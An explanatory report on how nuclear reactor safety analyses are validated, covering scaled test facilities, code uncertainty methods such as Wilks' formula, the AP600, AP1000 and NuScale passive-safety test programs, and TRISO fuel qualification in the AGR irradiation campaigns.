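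The horizontal pipes in the same facility also need one-seventh of the plant's diameter if the water is to flow at the plant's speed, but the Froude number is then about 2.6 times too high, and steam and water may mix where they should separate. To match the Froude number, the designers have to widen the pipes to a little over one-fifth of the plant's diameter, which slows the flow. They can then shorten the pipes to keep the volume right. According to Mascari and colleagues, several large facilities preserve the Froude number in their horizontal pipes, but not the velocity or length.

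Different phenomena matter in different phases of an accident, so a test facility can represent one phase well and another badly. For example, an oversized valve in the SPES-2 test facility distorted the later phases of a small-break accident, and Westinghouse relied on another facility for those phases.

Specialists have not agreed on how much distortion is acceptable. Mascari and colleagues call the criterion controversial and say available measures of distortion do not directly show its effect on the figure of merit. For example, an engineer may know that a ratio is 30% off without knowing how that affects the cladding temperature. Small distortions can also accumulate during a long accident.

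One way to estimate how a test facility's imperfections affect its results is to calculate the same accident for the plant, for a perfectly scaled model and for the facility as built. Differences between the results for the facility and the perfect model show the effect of the facility's heat losses, valves and other peculiarities. This is useful, but it relies on the type of code that the facility's data are supposed to validate.

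### Building and validating the code

A safety analysis code divides the plant into cells and calculates how mass, momentum and energy move between them. The conservation equations are exact within their assumptions, but there are more unknowns than equations. Developers therefore add closure relationships, which are formulas for quantities such as the friction between steam and water or the heat transferred from a hot surface to a fluid.

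The closure relationships are often the weakest part of the code, because many come directly from experiments and hold only in similar conditions. The NRC gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, under which heat flow is proportional to a difference in temperature. A code that uses it alone will be wrong where a surface is hot enough to lose much of its heat by radiation. Developers also need charts that predict whether steam and water will flow as bubbles, layers or droplets. Mascari and colleagues point out that most of these charts come from tests with air and water at low pressure in narrow pipes.

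Validation compares the code's results with measurements. The NRC wants the applicant to assess every model over the full range of conditions in the accident. The applicant must use the frozen version of the code it submitted, because even a small change can affect seemingly unrelated results. The test calculations must use the same code options as the plant calculations.

Measurements from real plants have no scaling distortion, but the NRC generally treats them only as confirmation because plants have few suitable instruments and rarely experience the accidents being studied.

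### Stating the uncertainty

Until 1988, US applicants had to analyze a loss of coolant using prescribed assumptions chosen to make the result look worse than reality. The NRC then began to allow "best-estimate" calculations, which aim to be realistic, if applicants state the uncertainty in the results. The older approach remains available. In 1989 the agency introduced a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), which combines uncertainties from the code and experiments, scaling, and the state of the plant. Analysts add a further allowance if the plant's conditions go beyond those of the tests.

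The NRC requires the combined uncertainty to be smaller than the design margin. If the best estimate of the peak cladding temperature is 900°C and the limit is about 1,200°C, the uncertainty must be less than 300°C.

A common way to calculate the uncertainty in a code's prediction comes from the German safety organization GRS. Analysts give each uncertain input, such as a friction factor or the initial power, a range and a probability distribution. They draw a random value for every input, run the code, and repeat. They use a formula named after the statistician Samuel Wilks to decide how many runs they need.

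The 95th percentile is the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Any single run therefore has a probability of 0.95 of staying below it, and the probability that 59 independent runs all do so is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The probability that all 59 runs fall below the 95th percentile is less than 5%. Analysts can thus be 95% confident that the hottest run is above the 95th percentile, and they use that run as the upper bound. With 58 runs, the probability would be 5.1%, slightly over the 5% limit. The closely related rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 runs.

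The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so an analysis with 50 uncertain inputs needs no more runs than one with five. This matters when each run takes hours. A stricter bound requires more runs, such as 299 for the 99th percentile.

On average, the hottest of 59 runs lies at about the 98th percentile, so the method usually gives a conservative bound. But about one batch in twenty gives a bound that is too low. If analysts ran two batches and reported the lower result, that risk would almost double, to 9.5%, so they need to fix the number of runs in advance and accept the result.

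Even when analysts follow the procedure perfectly, they obtain a percentile of what the code would calculate, which may differ from what the plant would do. All 59 runs use the same equations, cells and list of phenomena. If the code leaves out gas trapped in an injection pipe, every run leaves it out, and the runs may give similar but wrong temperatures. *Bayesian inference and non-linear extensions of the CIRCE method* (2019) makes a similar point about closure relationships: uncertainty about their form can remain after analysts have quantified the uncertainty of the numbers in them.

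The input ranges are another weak point. The NRC's TRACE code lets users vary 36 parameters in its physical models, and users may choose the ranges by expert judgment. If the ranges are too narrow, the bound will be too low, and more runs will not correct it. *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations* (2021) instead works backward from measurements to the parameter values that would explain them. It does this for the five parameters that mattered most in an experiment on steam in a fuel assembly. The resulting ranges are better supported than a guess, but they come from steady conditions in one experiment.

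Another approach uses a code's past errors to estimate the error in its prediction for the plant. Analysts compare the code's predictions with the results of integral tests at several scales. If the errors look random and do not grow with the size of the facility, the analysts assume errors of the same size for the plant. This accounts for some faults in the equations that the Wilks method would miss, provided those faults also affected the code's predictions of the tests.

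### Weak points and the profession's replies

If experts leave an important phenomenon out of the PIRT, nobody designs a test for it and the code may have no model of it. The NRC acknowledges that the early rankings can be subjective and asks applicants to revise them as results come in. Its reviewers can run their own calculations to check whether a phenomenon should rank higher. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) argues that the NRC's process still leaves too many judgments implicit, which makes validation less transparent.

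Integral tests guard against overlooked phenomena better than a second opinion does, because the water and steam in the facility can produce a phenomenon that nobody listed. But the tests can reveal only what happens at the facility's own size and with the components its designers included.

Developers can tune a code until it matches the tests, but errors that cancel in a test facility may not cancel in the plant. The NRC cites a code that predicted the peak cladding temperature well while water was refilling the core, but mispredicted how much of the core's volume was steam, which strongly affects cooling. The agency therefore wants a code's predictions compared with all the important measurements, not just the figures of merit.

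Blind predictions offer further protection because analysts must commit to their results before they see the measurements, so they cannot tune the code to that test. In a doctoral thesis, Kovtonyuk derived input ranges for two codes from separate-effects tests of core refilling, then checked them against blind calculations. A blind prediction is less convincing if the developers have already tuned the code to many similar tests.

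Two competent users can get different answers from the same code because each chooses how to divide the plant into cells and how much pressure loss to assume at bends and junctions. Mascari and colleagues warn that these pressure losses can strongly affect the course of an accident. They recommend keeping the cells in the plant model as close as possible in length to those in the test facility models. The NRC wants detailed user manuals and counts the user's choices as a source of uncertainty. International exercises, in which several teams calculate the same experiment or accident, show how much the answers vary. Stricter instructions will reduce this variation, but they could also lead every team to make the same mistake.

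The hardest problem is predicting how a plant will behave in conditions beyond the test data, where the codes have not been validated. After a large pipe break, emergency cooling water has to flow down a ring-shaped gap inside the reactor vessel while steam rushes up it and can sweep the water out through the break. A review of this effect in small facilities found that the flow pattern can change at larger sizes in ways that extrapolation cannot predict, so engineers needed full-size tests of that part of the vessel.

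Where full-size tests are impossible, engineers run counterpart tests, which reproduce the same accident in facilities of different sizes. Five facilities with between 1/712 and 1/48 of a plant's volume simulated a small pipe break, and their overall results were similar. Mascari and colleagues also report that the accuracy of computer codes need not depend on the size of the experiment. This is good evidence that scaled tests and codes can predict small breaks in pressurized-water reactors. But all five facilities had the plant's full height, so the comparison covers changes in width much better than changes in height. Mascari and colleagues caution that extrapolations beyond the largest facility are not guaranteed to hold. They also found that the data for existing water-cooled reactors did not cover some behavior of advanced ones, which needed further experiments.

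The last defense against a poor prediction is a conservative margin. A designer can lower the reactor's power or enlarge the water tank so that the fuel stays cool enough even if the prediction is poor. The NRC may accept less assessment of a change to a code if the method as a whole is very conservative, but the applicant has to show that it is. A pessimistic formula for heat transfer doesn't show this by itself, because an optimistic assumption elsewhere could outweigh it. Also, no one can calculate how much margin would be used up by a phenomenon that the analysis leaves out.

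## Tests behind the AP600, AP1000 and NuScale passive safety systems

In 1999, the AP600, a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor designed to produce 600 megawatts of electricity, became the first plant with passive emergency cooling to receive NRC certification. No AP600 was built, but its tests became the main evidence for the larger AP1000, which now operates in China and the United States. The tests gave good evidence about small pipe breaks in which no more than one important valve fails. NuScale's later program for a small passive reactor left a gap in the evidence on its steam generators, and the company and the NRC eventually managed that gap with operating rules and inspections.

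### How the AP600 handles a small pipe break

Gravity can't push water into a reactor at full pressure. A column of water 10 meters high exerts about 1 bar, while a pressurized-water reactor runs at about 155 bar. The AP600 therefore has to get rid of its own pressure, which it does by opening valves that let out far more steam than the original leak. The main steps are as follows:

1. Valves open below two makeup tanks, which sit above the reactor and hold cold water with boron, a neutron absorber. Cold water sinks into the reactor vessel, and hot water rises from a cold leg (a pipe that returns water to the vessel) to replace it. Later, steam from the cold leg fills the tops of the tanks and they drain.
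2. The falling water level in the makeup tanks triggers three stages of depressurization valves. These release steam from the top of the pressurizer, the vessel that normally controls the system's pressure. The steam passes through perforated pipes called spargers into the refueling water tank, a large tank inside the containment, and condenses there.
3. As the pressure falls, nitrogen gas pushes water into the reactor from two accumulators.
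4. A fourth stage of valves opens on the hot legs and vents straight into the containment. There are four of these valves, two on each hot leg.
5. With the reactor now close to the containment's pressure, water flows in by gravity from the refueling water tank.
6. When that tank runs low, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment flows back to the core. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and rejoins it.

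Throughout the early steps, a heat exchanger submerged in the refueling water tank also removes decay heat by natural circulation.

If the pressure falls too slowly, the makeup tanks and accumulators can run out before gravity injection begins. Rhee, Kukita and Schultz (1995), in *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing in the ROSA/AP600 Test*, name this as the main concern behind the NRC's own tests. They add that existing computer codes had not been checked enough at low pressures and with such weak driving forces, or for interactions among several flow paths.

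### Tests of single components

Westinghouse tested the features that differed from existing plants and for which it had no directly applicable data, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. It tested some of them at full size. For the depressurization system, engineers blew steam through a full-size sparger into a tank of water. They then tested a full-size set of valves and pipes with steam and water at the VAPORE facility in Casaccia, Italy. The sparger worked at every flow rate tested and at water temperatures up to boiling. The forces on the tank were largest when its water was cold.

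Westinghouse also tested parts that have to work with very little driving force. Check valves, which let water flow only one way, normally open under strong pressure from a pump, so the company measured how they opened under the small pressure differences that gravity provides. It tested the submerged heat exchanger using three full-length tubes in a tank. The water mixed well, and the results indicated that the refueling water tank would not release steam into the containment for about two hours.

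The makeup tank was harder to test because it was too large to copy at full size, so engineers used a model with one-eighth of its diameter and half its height. They worried that steam entering the top would condense violently on the cold water, which could delay draining or send a shock through the pipes. To spread the incoming steam, they fitted a diffuser, a short capped pipe with holes in its side. They tested the model at pressures from 10 to 2,235 pounds per square inch and at several drain rates. The diffuser kept the mixing to about the top 30 centimeters of water, and no shocks occurred.

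During preliminary runs, however, one diffuser bent permanently out of shape. *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* attributes the damage to high-pressure steam entering an empty tank, which exposed the diffuser to conditions beyond its design. Westinghouse called the damage a fatigue failure and did not expect it to occur during a plant's life. Other diffusers survived more realistic tests. The explanation is plausible because a plant's makeup tanks are full of cold water when an accident starts, but it comes from the company that designed the diffuser.

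Westinghouse also had to show that the containment could shed heat. In an accident, water runs down the outside of the steel shell and evaporates while air rises past it. Engineers poured water over a full-size segment covering one-eighth of the dome to see how the water spread, and tested models of the plant in wind tunnels to check that wind would not disrupt the airflow. They also built a one-eighth-scale containment. Its steam flow was too low and steady to reproduce the first rush of steam from a broken pipe, so Westinghouse used the data only for individual processes, such as condensation on the walls.

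### Three models of the whole system

Three integral facilities, all with electric heaters in place of fuel, tested whether the steps in the AP600's passive safety response would follow one another in time, which no component test could show.

| | SPES-2 | APEX | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Italy | Oregon State University | Japan |
| Height | Full | One-quarter | Full |
| Pressure | Full | Reduced | Full |
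| Volume relative to the AP600 | 1/395 | About 1/200 | 1/30 |
| Who ran AP600 tests there | Westinghouse | Westinghouse and the NRC | The NRC, with a Japanese institute |

SPES-2 ran at the plant's real pressures and temperatures, but it was very narrow for its height. An ordinary makeup tank of that size, built for full pressure, would have had so much steel per liter of water that its walls would have condensed far too much steam. The designers instead put a thin-walled tank inside a thicker vessel and pressurized the gap to about 70 bar, so the thin wall did not have to withstand the full pressure alone.

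APEX could not reach the plant's full pressure, but its wider pipes and vessels suited the slow flows late in an accident. It could also follow an accident for much longer than SPES-2, whose tests ended when gravity injection began. Westinghouse's judgment of the two facilities, phase by phase, was roughly this:

| Phase of a small break | SPES-2 | APEX |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure, until the fourth stage opens | Good | Not relied on |
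| Transition to gravity injection | Unclear | Good |
| Gravity injection from the refueling water tank | Distorted | Good |
| Recirculation from the containment floor | Not simulated | Good |

The entry is "unclear" because *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* contradicts itself. It concludes both that the oversized fourth-stage valve in SPES-2 distorted the transition phase and that SPES-2 represented that phase acceptably. The contradiction matters little for the overall case if APEX represented the transition well, but it means the two facilities can't be used to check each other in the phase where the AP600 is most unlike older plants.

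ROSA was much larger than the other two, and the NRC used it for accidents in which the pressure stays high for a long time. Because it was an existing facility modeled on a different reactor, it had only one cold leg in each loop instead of two. Both makeup tanks normally drew from the same cold leg, which made it hard to see whether they might behave differently, so the operators installed a second pipe arrangement that separated them. Westinghouse changed the AP600 just after ROSA's refueling water tank was in place, which left that tank about a third too small. Its water warmed up and its level fell too quickly. The NRC ran one test to find out how much this mattered.

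The core stayed covered in every SPES-2 test, including one with a complete break of a pipe that carries emergency water into the vessel. It also stayed covered in all of Westinghouse's APEX tests of accidents the plant's design must withstand. Rhee and colleagues report that the core was effectively cooled in all of the first 14 ROSA tests.

The tests also showed some behavior that deserved closer study. In APEX, water levels and flows oscillated during the long recirculation phase, and the makeup tanks refilled as steam condensed in them. In ROSA, system-wide oscillations began shortly after the fourth-stage valves opened and lasted until cold water had greatly reduced boiling in the core. Rhee and colleagues also marked two other effects for further study. Condensing steam caused pressure swings and water hammer, and large temperature differences built up in the cold leg where water returned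 from the submerged heat exchanger. None of these effects threatened to overheat the core in the tests, but large temperature differences can fatigue a pipe over time.

ROSA also helped explain why the feared violent condensation in the makeup tanks did not happen. Circulation from the cold leg had warmed the water at the top of the tanks before they drained, so the steam came into contact with hot water instead of cold. Researchers had checked for the same problem in the component test of a single tank, but only a model of the whole system could show that the earlier steps of the accident would warm the water first.

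The NRC's own tests gave it data that did not come from the applicant, including data on accidents with several failures at once, but it did not need these tests to certify the AP600. Westinghouse did not use the NRC's APEX results in its application.

### Reusing the AP600 tests for the AP1000

The AP600 was too small to compete on price, so Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000, which produces about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. In July 2001, the company argued that the AP1000 did not need a new test program.

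The AP600 and AP1000 had very similar PIRTs, and the component tests had covered the pressures, temperatures and flows that Westinghouse expected in the AP1000. Engineers then recalculated the scaling ratios for the AP1000 and found that at least one of the two Westinghouse facilities, SPES-2 or APEX, still represented each phase of a small break acceptably. Westinghouse therefore argued that a code that could predict the results from both facilities could also analyze the AP1000 conservatively.

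This worked because Westinghouse had kept the AP600's layout for the AP1000. APEX represented how the pressurizer drains during the transition to gravity injection only marginally, but it did so better for the AP1000 than for the AP600, the plant it was built to represent.

The weak point was the AP1000's higher power per unit of cooling-system volume. After shutdown, its core boils more water than the AP600's, and the extra steam leaves faster through the hot legs and fourth-stage valves, carrying more water with it. The vessel loses this water, and the heavier mixture is harder to push through the valves, so the pressure falls more slowly and gravity injection starts later. The original APEX tests used too little power to reproduce this water loss fully for the AP1000.

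New experiments followed despite Westinghouse's argument. *Confirmatory Testing Investigating Advanced Passive Plant Thermal-Hydraulics* (Welter, Bajorek and colleagues, 2005) describes how Oregon State University modified APEX in 2002 to represent the AP1000. The university increased the heating power, installed larger makeup tanks, a new pressurizer and wider fourth-stage pipes, and reduced the resistance in several lines. The DOE then sponsored tests of accidents within the design basis, the set of accidents that a plant's safety systems must handle, while the NRC sponsored tests of worse accidents.

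The *AP1000 Design Control Document* nevertheless treats the AP600 program, including the NRC's earlier APEX tests, as a sufficient basis for its case. The later tests therefore served mainly as a check. If their results had contradicted the codes, the argument for reusing the AP600 data would have failed at its weakest point.

### When more than one valve fails

For accidents within the design basis, a designer normally has to assume the worst single failure of safety equipment. The NRC went further in its tests in the modified APEX by disabling several fourth-stage valves. The effect depended on how many valves were disabled and on which side, because only one of the plant's two hot legs is connected to the pressurizer.

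| Accident | Failed fourth-stage valves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete break of an injection line (DOE test) | 1 of 4, on the side without the pressurizer | Core covered |
| Same break | 2 of 4, on the pressurizer side | Core covered |
| Same break | 2 of 4, on the side without the pressurizer | Core uncovered |
| Small break in a cold leg | 2 of 4, on the side without the pressurizer | Core overheated |
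| Loss of all AC power, no break | 1 of 4, on the side without the pressurizer | Core covered |
| Loss of cooling during a cold shutdown, no break | 3 of 4 | Core covered |

When both valves on the pressurizer side failed, the pressure still fell far enough for water to flow from the refueling water tank. The heaters warmed slightly just before the water arrived, and the model then reached stable recirculation.

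With both valves failed on the other side, gravity injection came much later. Steam left through the valves on the pressurizer side, and liquid water made up a large part of the flow by weight. Welter and colleagues found that this continued even after the water in the vessel had dropped below the hot leg. Steam carried droplets from the boiling surface up through the vessel and out. Water also stayed trapped in the pressurizer, whereas in the DOE's test with a single failure it had drained and helped to fill the vessel. The level in the core kept falling until the heaters overheated and shut off automatically. Injection began only after the boiling stopped. In a real plant, decay heat would have kept the water boiling.

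The NRC moved the break to a cold leg to see whether the injection-line break had caused the earlier overheating. The core overheated again, and gravity injection had not started when the heaters shut off.

The single-failure test came closer to this outcome than its result suggests. For part of that test, the core received no injection and relied on water already in the vessel. One more failed valve on the same side was enough to uncover the core. Yet in the cold-shutdown test, with much less heat to remove, the core stayed covered with only one valve working. The number of failed valves is therefore a poor guide to safety, because the result also depends on their location, the accident and the amount of decay heat.

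The core of an AP1000 with the same failures would not necessarily melt. A scaling analysis found that APEX exaggerates the loss of droplets when the water level is low, so a real plant might do somewhat better. The automatic shutoff also ended the tests before they could show how hot the core would have become.

Welter and colleagues stress that several valves are very unlikely to fail at once. The fourth-stage valves open with an explosive charge. If each one failed once in 220 demands, like the explosive-operated valves that Ma and colleagues counted, and the failures were independent, a particular pair would both fail about once in 50,000 demands. An accident would also have to happen first. But a common cause, such as a manufacturing fault, could disable both valves. Tests in APEX could not measure how likely that is, because the operators chose which valves would fail.

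The tests supported the AP1000's certification. Welter and colleagues concluded from the test results and Westinghouse's calculations that the core would stay covered in every design-basis accident. The NRC certified the design in January 2006. The owners of finished plants later tested some of the passive systems again during startup.

### NuScale's certification and what it left out

Reyes, who did the scaling analysis for the modified APEX, also co-founded NuScale. Its reactor avoids much of the AP1000's sequence by keeping the water close to the core. The core, steam generators and pressurizer sit in one vessel, so there are no large pipes between them to break. A steel containment fits closely around the vessel and stands in a deep pool. In an emergency, valves release steam into the containment, where it condenses against the cold wall and flows back to the core. The reactor needs no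 extra cooling water, and it runs without coolant pumps even in normal operation.

NuScale tested the whole system in its own integral facility at Oregon State University. According to Power Magazine, the NRC's evaluation also drew on tests of the steam generator and of critical heat flux, the point at which a film of steam prevents fuel from cooling properly.

By 2020, the evidence was good enough for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, to support certifying NuScale's design. But that August, World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reported that the NRC's staff had proposed to exclude three subjects from certification: the design of a shield wall, possible leaks from a system that monitors combustible gas after an accident, and the strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes. The committee also asked to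 review later tests of the emergency valves and the plan for dealing with boron dilution. Boron dilution occurs when steam condenses into water without boron, which could restart the chain reaction if it reached the core.

The NRC certified the design in January 2023 with the three exclusions. Certification normally settles a safety question for every later plant of the same design, but if a question is excluded, the company applying for a license must supply the missing evidence. This is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a whole design over one component, as long as the component can still be changed. A late change to NuScale's steam generator could be expensive because the generator is built into the reactor vessel.

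### Flow oscillations in the steam generator

In most pressurized-water reactors, hot reactor water flows inside the steam generator tubes and the water outside them boils. In NuScale's reactor, the hot reactor water flows outside long coiled tubes, and the water inside them enters at the bottom, boils and leaves as steam at the top. Many tubes share the same inlet and outlet chambers, so the pressure difference between the two ends is almost the same for every tube.

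This arrangement can cause density wave oscillations. If slightly more water enters one tube, boiling starts farther up. The change in density takes time to travel through the tube, so the resistance of the boiling section changes only after a delay. At certain delays, this change reinforces the next swing in flow instead of damping it. The flow in the tube then rises and falls repeatedly, and the flow in neighboring tubes changes to compensate.

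The swings repeatedly heat and cool the metal and can wear the tubes where they touch their supports. If the flow reversed strongly enough, steam could reach the inlet and collapse there, causing erosion or water hammer. A leaking tube would also let reactor water into the steam system.

A narrow restriction at a tube's inlet makes the flow more stable because its resistance responds immediately to changes in flow, which counteracts the delayed response farther up the tube. NuScale fitted these restrictors to its tubes and hoped to show that they would prevent oscillations throughout operation.

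### From the SIET tests to an operating limit

The question became more pressing when NuScale raised the heat output of each reactor from 160 to 250 megawatts for a new version, the US460. In 2022, the company measured oscillations in coiled tubes at SIET, a laboratory in Piacenza, Italy. Hot water heated the tubes from outside, as it would in the reactor. That December, NuScale submitted a method based on its safety analysis code, NRELAP5, for predicting when oscillations would start.

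The NRC staff considered the report too incomplete to review because the submission lacked the test data files, which they needed to compare the code's predictions with the measurements. They cited the requirement in section 50.43(e) for sufficient data to assess an applicant's codes. They also complained that the requested approval differed between parts of the report and was in some places much broader than predicting the start of oscillations.

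NuScale (2023) supplied the data files and narrowed its request. The revised method would predict only the onset of oscillations, between 20% and 100% of full power. NuScale deleted a passage that said the method could provide information for calculating stress and fatigue. It had also said that a sample calculation showed stable operation at full power, but now presented that calculation as an illustration.

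This method is missing from NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, a list of supporting reports updated in August 2026. By February 2025, NuScale had taken a different approach. Its representatives told an ACRS subcommittee that they could not rule out oscillations throughout operation, according to the transcript, NRC's *ACRS NuScale Subcommittee Open Session* (2025). They proposed to monitor the temperature difference between the hot reactor water and the steam leaving the tubes. Oscillations should not occur as long as the difference stays above a set curve. Operators count any time below the curve as if oscillations were occurring, up to a total of 2,840 days, or nearly eight years, over the life of a reactor.

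Walter Kirchner, who chaired the meeting, asked why operators should be allowed to run below the curve. NuScale replied that oscillations cause damage slowly and pose no immediate danger, and that plants already count other kinds of wear this way. It also planned for the control system to keep the reactor well away from the curve.

The NRC staff accepted the temperature limit as reasonable protection against the start of oscillations, but they declined to approve NRELAP5 for calculating oscillations in general or conditions in the tubes once oscillations are under way. This matters because the 2,840-day allowance depends on how much damage the tubes suffer under those conditions. The staff had other grounds for confidence, having used the NRC's own TRACE code to check that boiling was very unlikely to reach the tube inlets and reviewed NuScale's calculations of erosion and stress in case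 it did.

Dennis Bley, a consultant to the committee, said that a systematic error in the predictions could affect many tubes in the same way, and several might fail together. Committee member Vesna Dimitrijevic noted that the plant's risk assessment assumed the failure of only one tube. NuScale answered that it had also calculated cases with more frequent tube failures and with the complete loss of the cooling system that uses the steam generators, and had found no substantial difference in the results. These calculations address the consequences of Bley's scenario but not its likelihood.

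Separate tests at SIET examined vibration caused by reactor water flowing past the outside of the tubes. NuScale used full-size tubes, though fewer than in the reactor, and found no harmful vibration even when it raised the flow beyond the equivalent of 250% power. The model had an older design of tube supports, but the NRC's reviewers judged that this did not invalidate the result. The engineers also found that pressure sensors could detect a vibrating tube, so NuScale planned to use them in the first reactor instead of attaching instruments to individual tubes.

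### Approval of the uprated design

ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (May 2025) recommended approval. The committee acknowledged that NuScale had not shown by testing that it could avoid harmful oscillations and had chosen to manage them instead. Oscillations might still occur during startup, at low power and in other temporary conditions, and would slowly damage the tubes. The committee judged that the time limit and inspections together would keep the damage acceptable.

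NuScale had better answers to most of the other open questions. It had completed tests of the emergency valves, which resolved the committee's remaining doubts about whether they would open on demand. A device that recombines hydrogen and oxygen removed the need for the gas monitoring system. To address boron dilution, NuScale added holes to improve mixing inside the reactor and placed baskets of boron in the containment. The calculated margin against a restart of the chain reaction was still small, and the ACRS asked NuScale to state how conservative its calculation was. The NRC staff's own simulations of the mixing supported the company's conclusion.

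The NRC approved the US460 on May 29, 2025 (*Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant*, 2025). The approval no longer excluded the steam generator, but some of the evidence will have to come from the first reactor. Inspectors will examine every tube before operation and again at the first refueling. In that first reactor, they will also check at least 20% of the tubes at each later refueling, and no tube may go more than 72 months of full-power operation without an inspection. Greg Makar of the NRC staff told the subcommittee that the extra checks were worthwhile even without the oscillations, because with no operating record, a clean inspection after the first cycle could give the false impression that problems would never develop.

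## Qualifying coated-particle fuel and relying on it to contain radioactivity

If the fuel in an AP1000 or a NuScale reactor failed, a steel containment would hold in most of the radioactive material. X-energy's helium-cooled Xe-100 has no such containment. Its main barrier is its TRISO (tristructural isotropic) fuel, which consists of uranium kernels the size of poppy seeds, wrapped in layers of carbon and silicon carbide.

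In three main test campaigns, a DOE program irradiated nearly a million TRISO particles to measure how often they fail. The program produced good evidence about fuel in helium at up to about 1,600°C, but much less evidence exists on fuel exposed to steam or air. In the largest campaign, overheated instruments apparently damaged the fuel, which made the results less useful.

### The layers of a TRISO particle

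A finished particle is slightly less than a millimeter across.

| Layer, from the center | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium kernel | Produces the heat and retains many fission products | Gas from the kernel can raise the pressure, and a kernel can migrate into its coatings |
| Porous carbon buffer | Gives fission gases room to collect | It can shrink, tear away and crack the next layer |
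| Inner dense carbon | Helps to hold in gas and supports the next layer | It can crack |
| Silicon carbide | Blocks metals such as cesium and gives the particle strength | It can break, corrode or, at very high temperatures, decompose |
| Outer dense carbon | Squeezes the silicon carbide, which helps to keep it intact | It can crack, or burn in air |

Fission frees oxygen from uranium oxide, and the oxygen can combine with carbon to form carbon monoxide, which raises the pressure in the particle. The US program therefore replaced the uranium dioxide used in older fuel with uranium oxycarbide, a mixture of oxide and carbide in which the carbide takes up the freed oxygen. The designers expected about 30% carbide to keep the amount of gas acceptable up to a burnup of 20%, the point at which 20% of the original uranium atoms have split.

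If only the silicon carbide fails, cesium can escape while the carbon layers still hold in the gases. A full TRISO failure means that every coating has failed. Silver can escape even through intact coatings. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* of an EPRI report on the fuel, individual particles released anything from none to all of their silver.

### How the program made and irradiated its fuel

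Fuel qualification means showing that fuel made to a given specification will perform predictably in a stated range of conditions. Engineers have to document the test fuel's properties, temperature, burnup and neutron exposure, because the results apply only within those ranges.

The DOE's Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) program did this qualification work at Idaho National Laboratory. *AGR 5/6/7 Irradiation Test Final As-Run Report* (Pham, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for the last campaign. The manufacturer, BWX Technologies, coated the kernels in batches, mixed the batches, and covered the particles with graphite powder and resin. It then pressed them into 25-millimeter-long cylinders called compacts, each containing about 2,200 to 3,400 particles.

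Engineers sealed the compacts in five capsules and put them in the laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor. They controlled the temperature by pumping a mixture of helium and neon through a narrow gap around the fuel. Neon conducts heat less well than helium, so adding more of it made the fuel hotter. Burnup accumulated up to three times as fast as in a power reactor. Earlier US and German tests had suggested that results become less representative above that rate.

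The gas also carried any escaping krypton and xenon to radiation detectors. Engineers divided the rate at which each gas escaped by the rate at which fission produced it. From this release-to-birth ratio, *R/B*, they estimated the number of failed particles:

failures = (measured *R/B* × number of particles) ÷ (*R/B* of one bare kernel) − bare kernels at the start

Some of the krypton released during a test comes from manufacturing defects and stray uranium outside the coatings, so engineers subtract that share when they count particles that failed during irradiation. Suppose a capsule holds 300,000 particles and releases 0.001% of the krypton it produces, while a bare kernel releases 1%. The capsule is then releasing as much krypton as 300 bare kernels would. If defects and stray uranium were equivalent to 25 bare kernels at the start, 275 particles have failed since. A separate irradiation,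 AGR-3/4, included failed fuel so that engineers could measure how much gas a bare kernel releases.

The three main campaigns gave these results for oxycarbide fuel:

| | AGR-1 | AGR-2 | AGR-5/6/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | About 300,000 | 114,000 | 570,000 |
| Burnup | 11.3–19.6% | 7.3–13.2% | 5.7–15.3% |
| Average fuel temperature* | 955–1,136°C | 987–1,296°C | 756–1,313°C |
| Failures during irradiation | 0 | 0 to 4 | Hundreds, nearly all in one capsule |

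*By compact for AGR-1 and by capsule for the others.

### What the first two campaigns prove

By the rule of three, no failures among 300,000 particles gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 100,000. The NRC's evaluation gives 1.1 in 100,000. If all four suspected failures in AGR-2 were real, the bound there is about 9.15 ÷ 114,000, or 8 in 100,000.

The designers' specification allowed about 20 failures per 100,000 particles in normal operation. Both results are below that limit, AGR-1 by a factor of 18 and AGR-2 by about 2.5. In a core with 4 billion particles, the specification would allow 800,000 failures, while the AGR-1 bound corresponds to about 44,000. Designers of TRISO-fueled reactors therefore expect some particles to fail and calculate how much radioactive material will escape from them.

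The bounds rely on the particles failing independently. A bad production batch or a hot region of the core could damage thousands of particles at once. Because the 300,000 particles came from a few batches, they are weaker evidence against such common-cause failures than 300,000 independent samples would be. AGR-2 helps because its fuel was made in a different production run, at a different scale, and performed about as well.

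### The failures in AGR-5/6/7

The last campaign ran from February 2018 to July 2020 and was meant to confirm the performance of the final fuel design. Four capsules represented normal operation, and Capsule 3 was deliberately run hotter.

| Capsule | Particles | Average temperature early in the test | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307,625 | 1,030°C | 180–440, then unknown |
| 2 | 72,480 | 827°C | 1–4 |
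| 3 | 54,360 | 1,290°C | About 15 |
| 4 | 52,728 | 842°C | 0 |
| 5 | 81,432 | 726°C | 0 |

About 1 in 3,600 particles in Capsule 3 failed, which is not surprising because its hottest fuel averaged 1,432°C. The failures in Capsule 1 were unexpected. According to Idaho National Laboratory, its gas release rose sharply on September 30, 2019, and the operators stopped the gas flow six days later. Without it, the detectors could not count further failures.

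The likely cause was nickel from overheated thermocouples (temperature sensors). Nickel attacks silicon carbide. Cai (2023), in *Initial results from electron microscopy from AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 1 fuel*, took X-ray images of four particles from one compact. One particle had lost its buffer and inner carbon layer, and foreign material appeared to have penetrated its silicon carbide. Cai then used an electron microscope and found nickel in the silicon carbide of other particles from the same compact, but none in particles from a second compact. Cai examined only a few particles, but the pattern fits damage from a local source of nickel.

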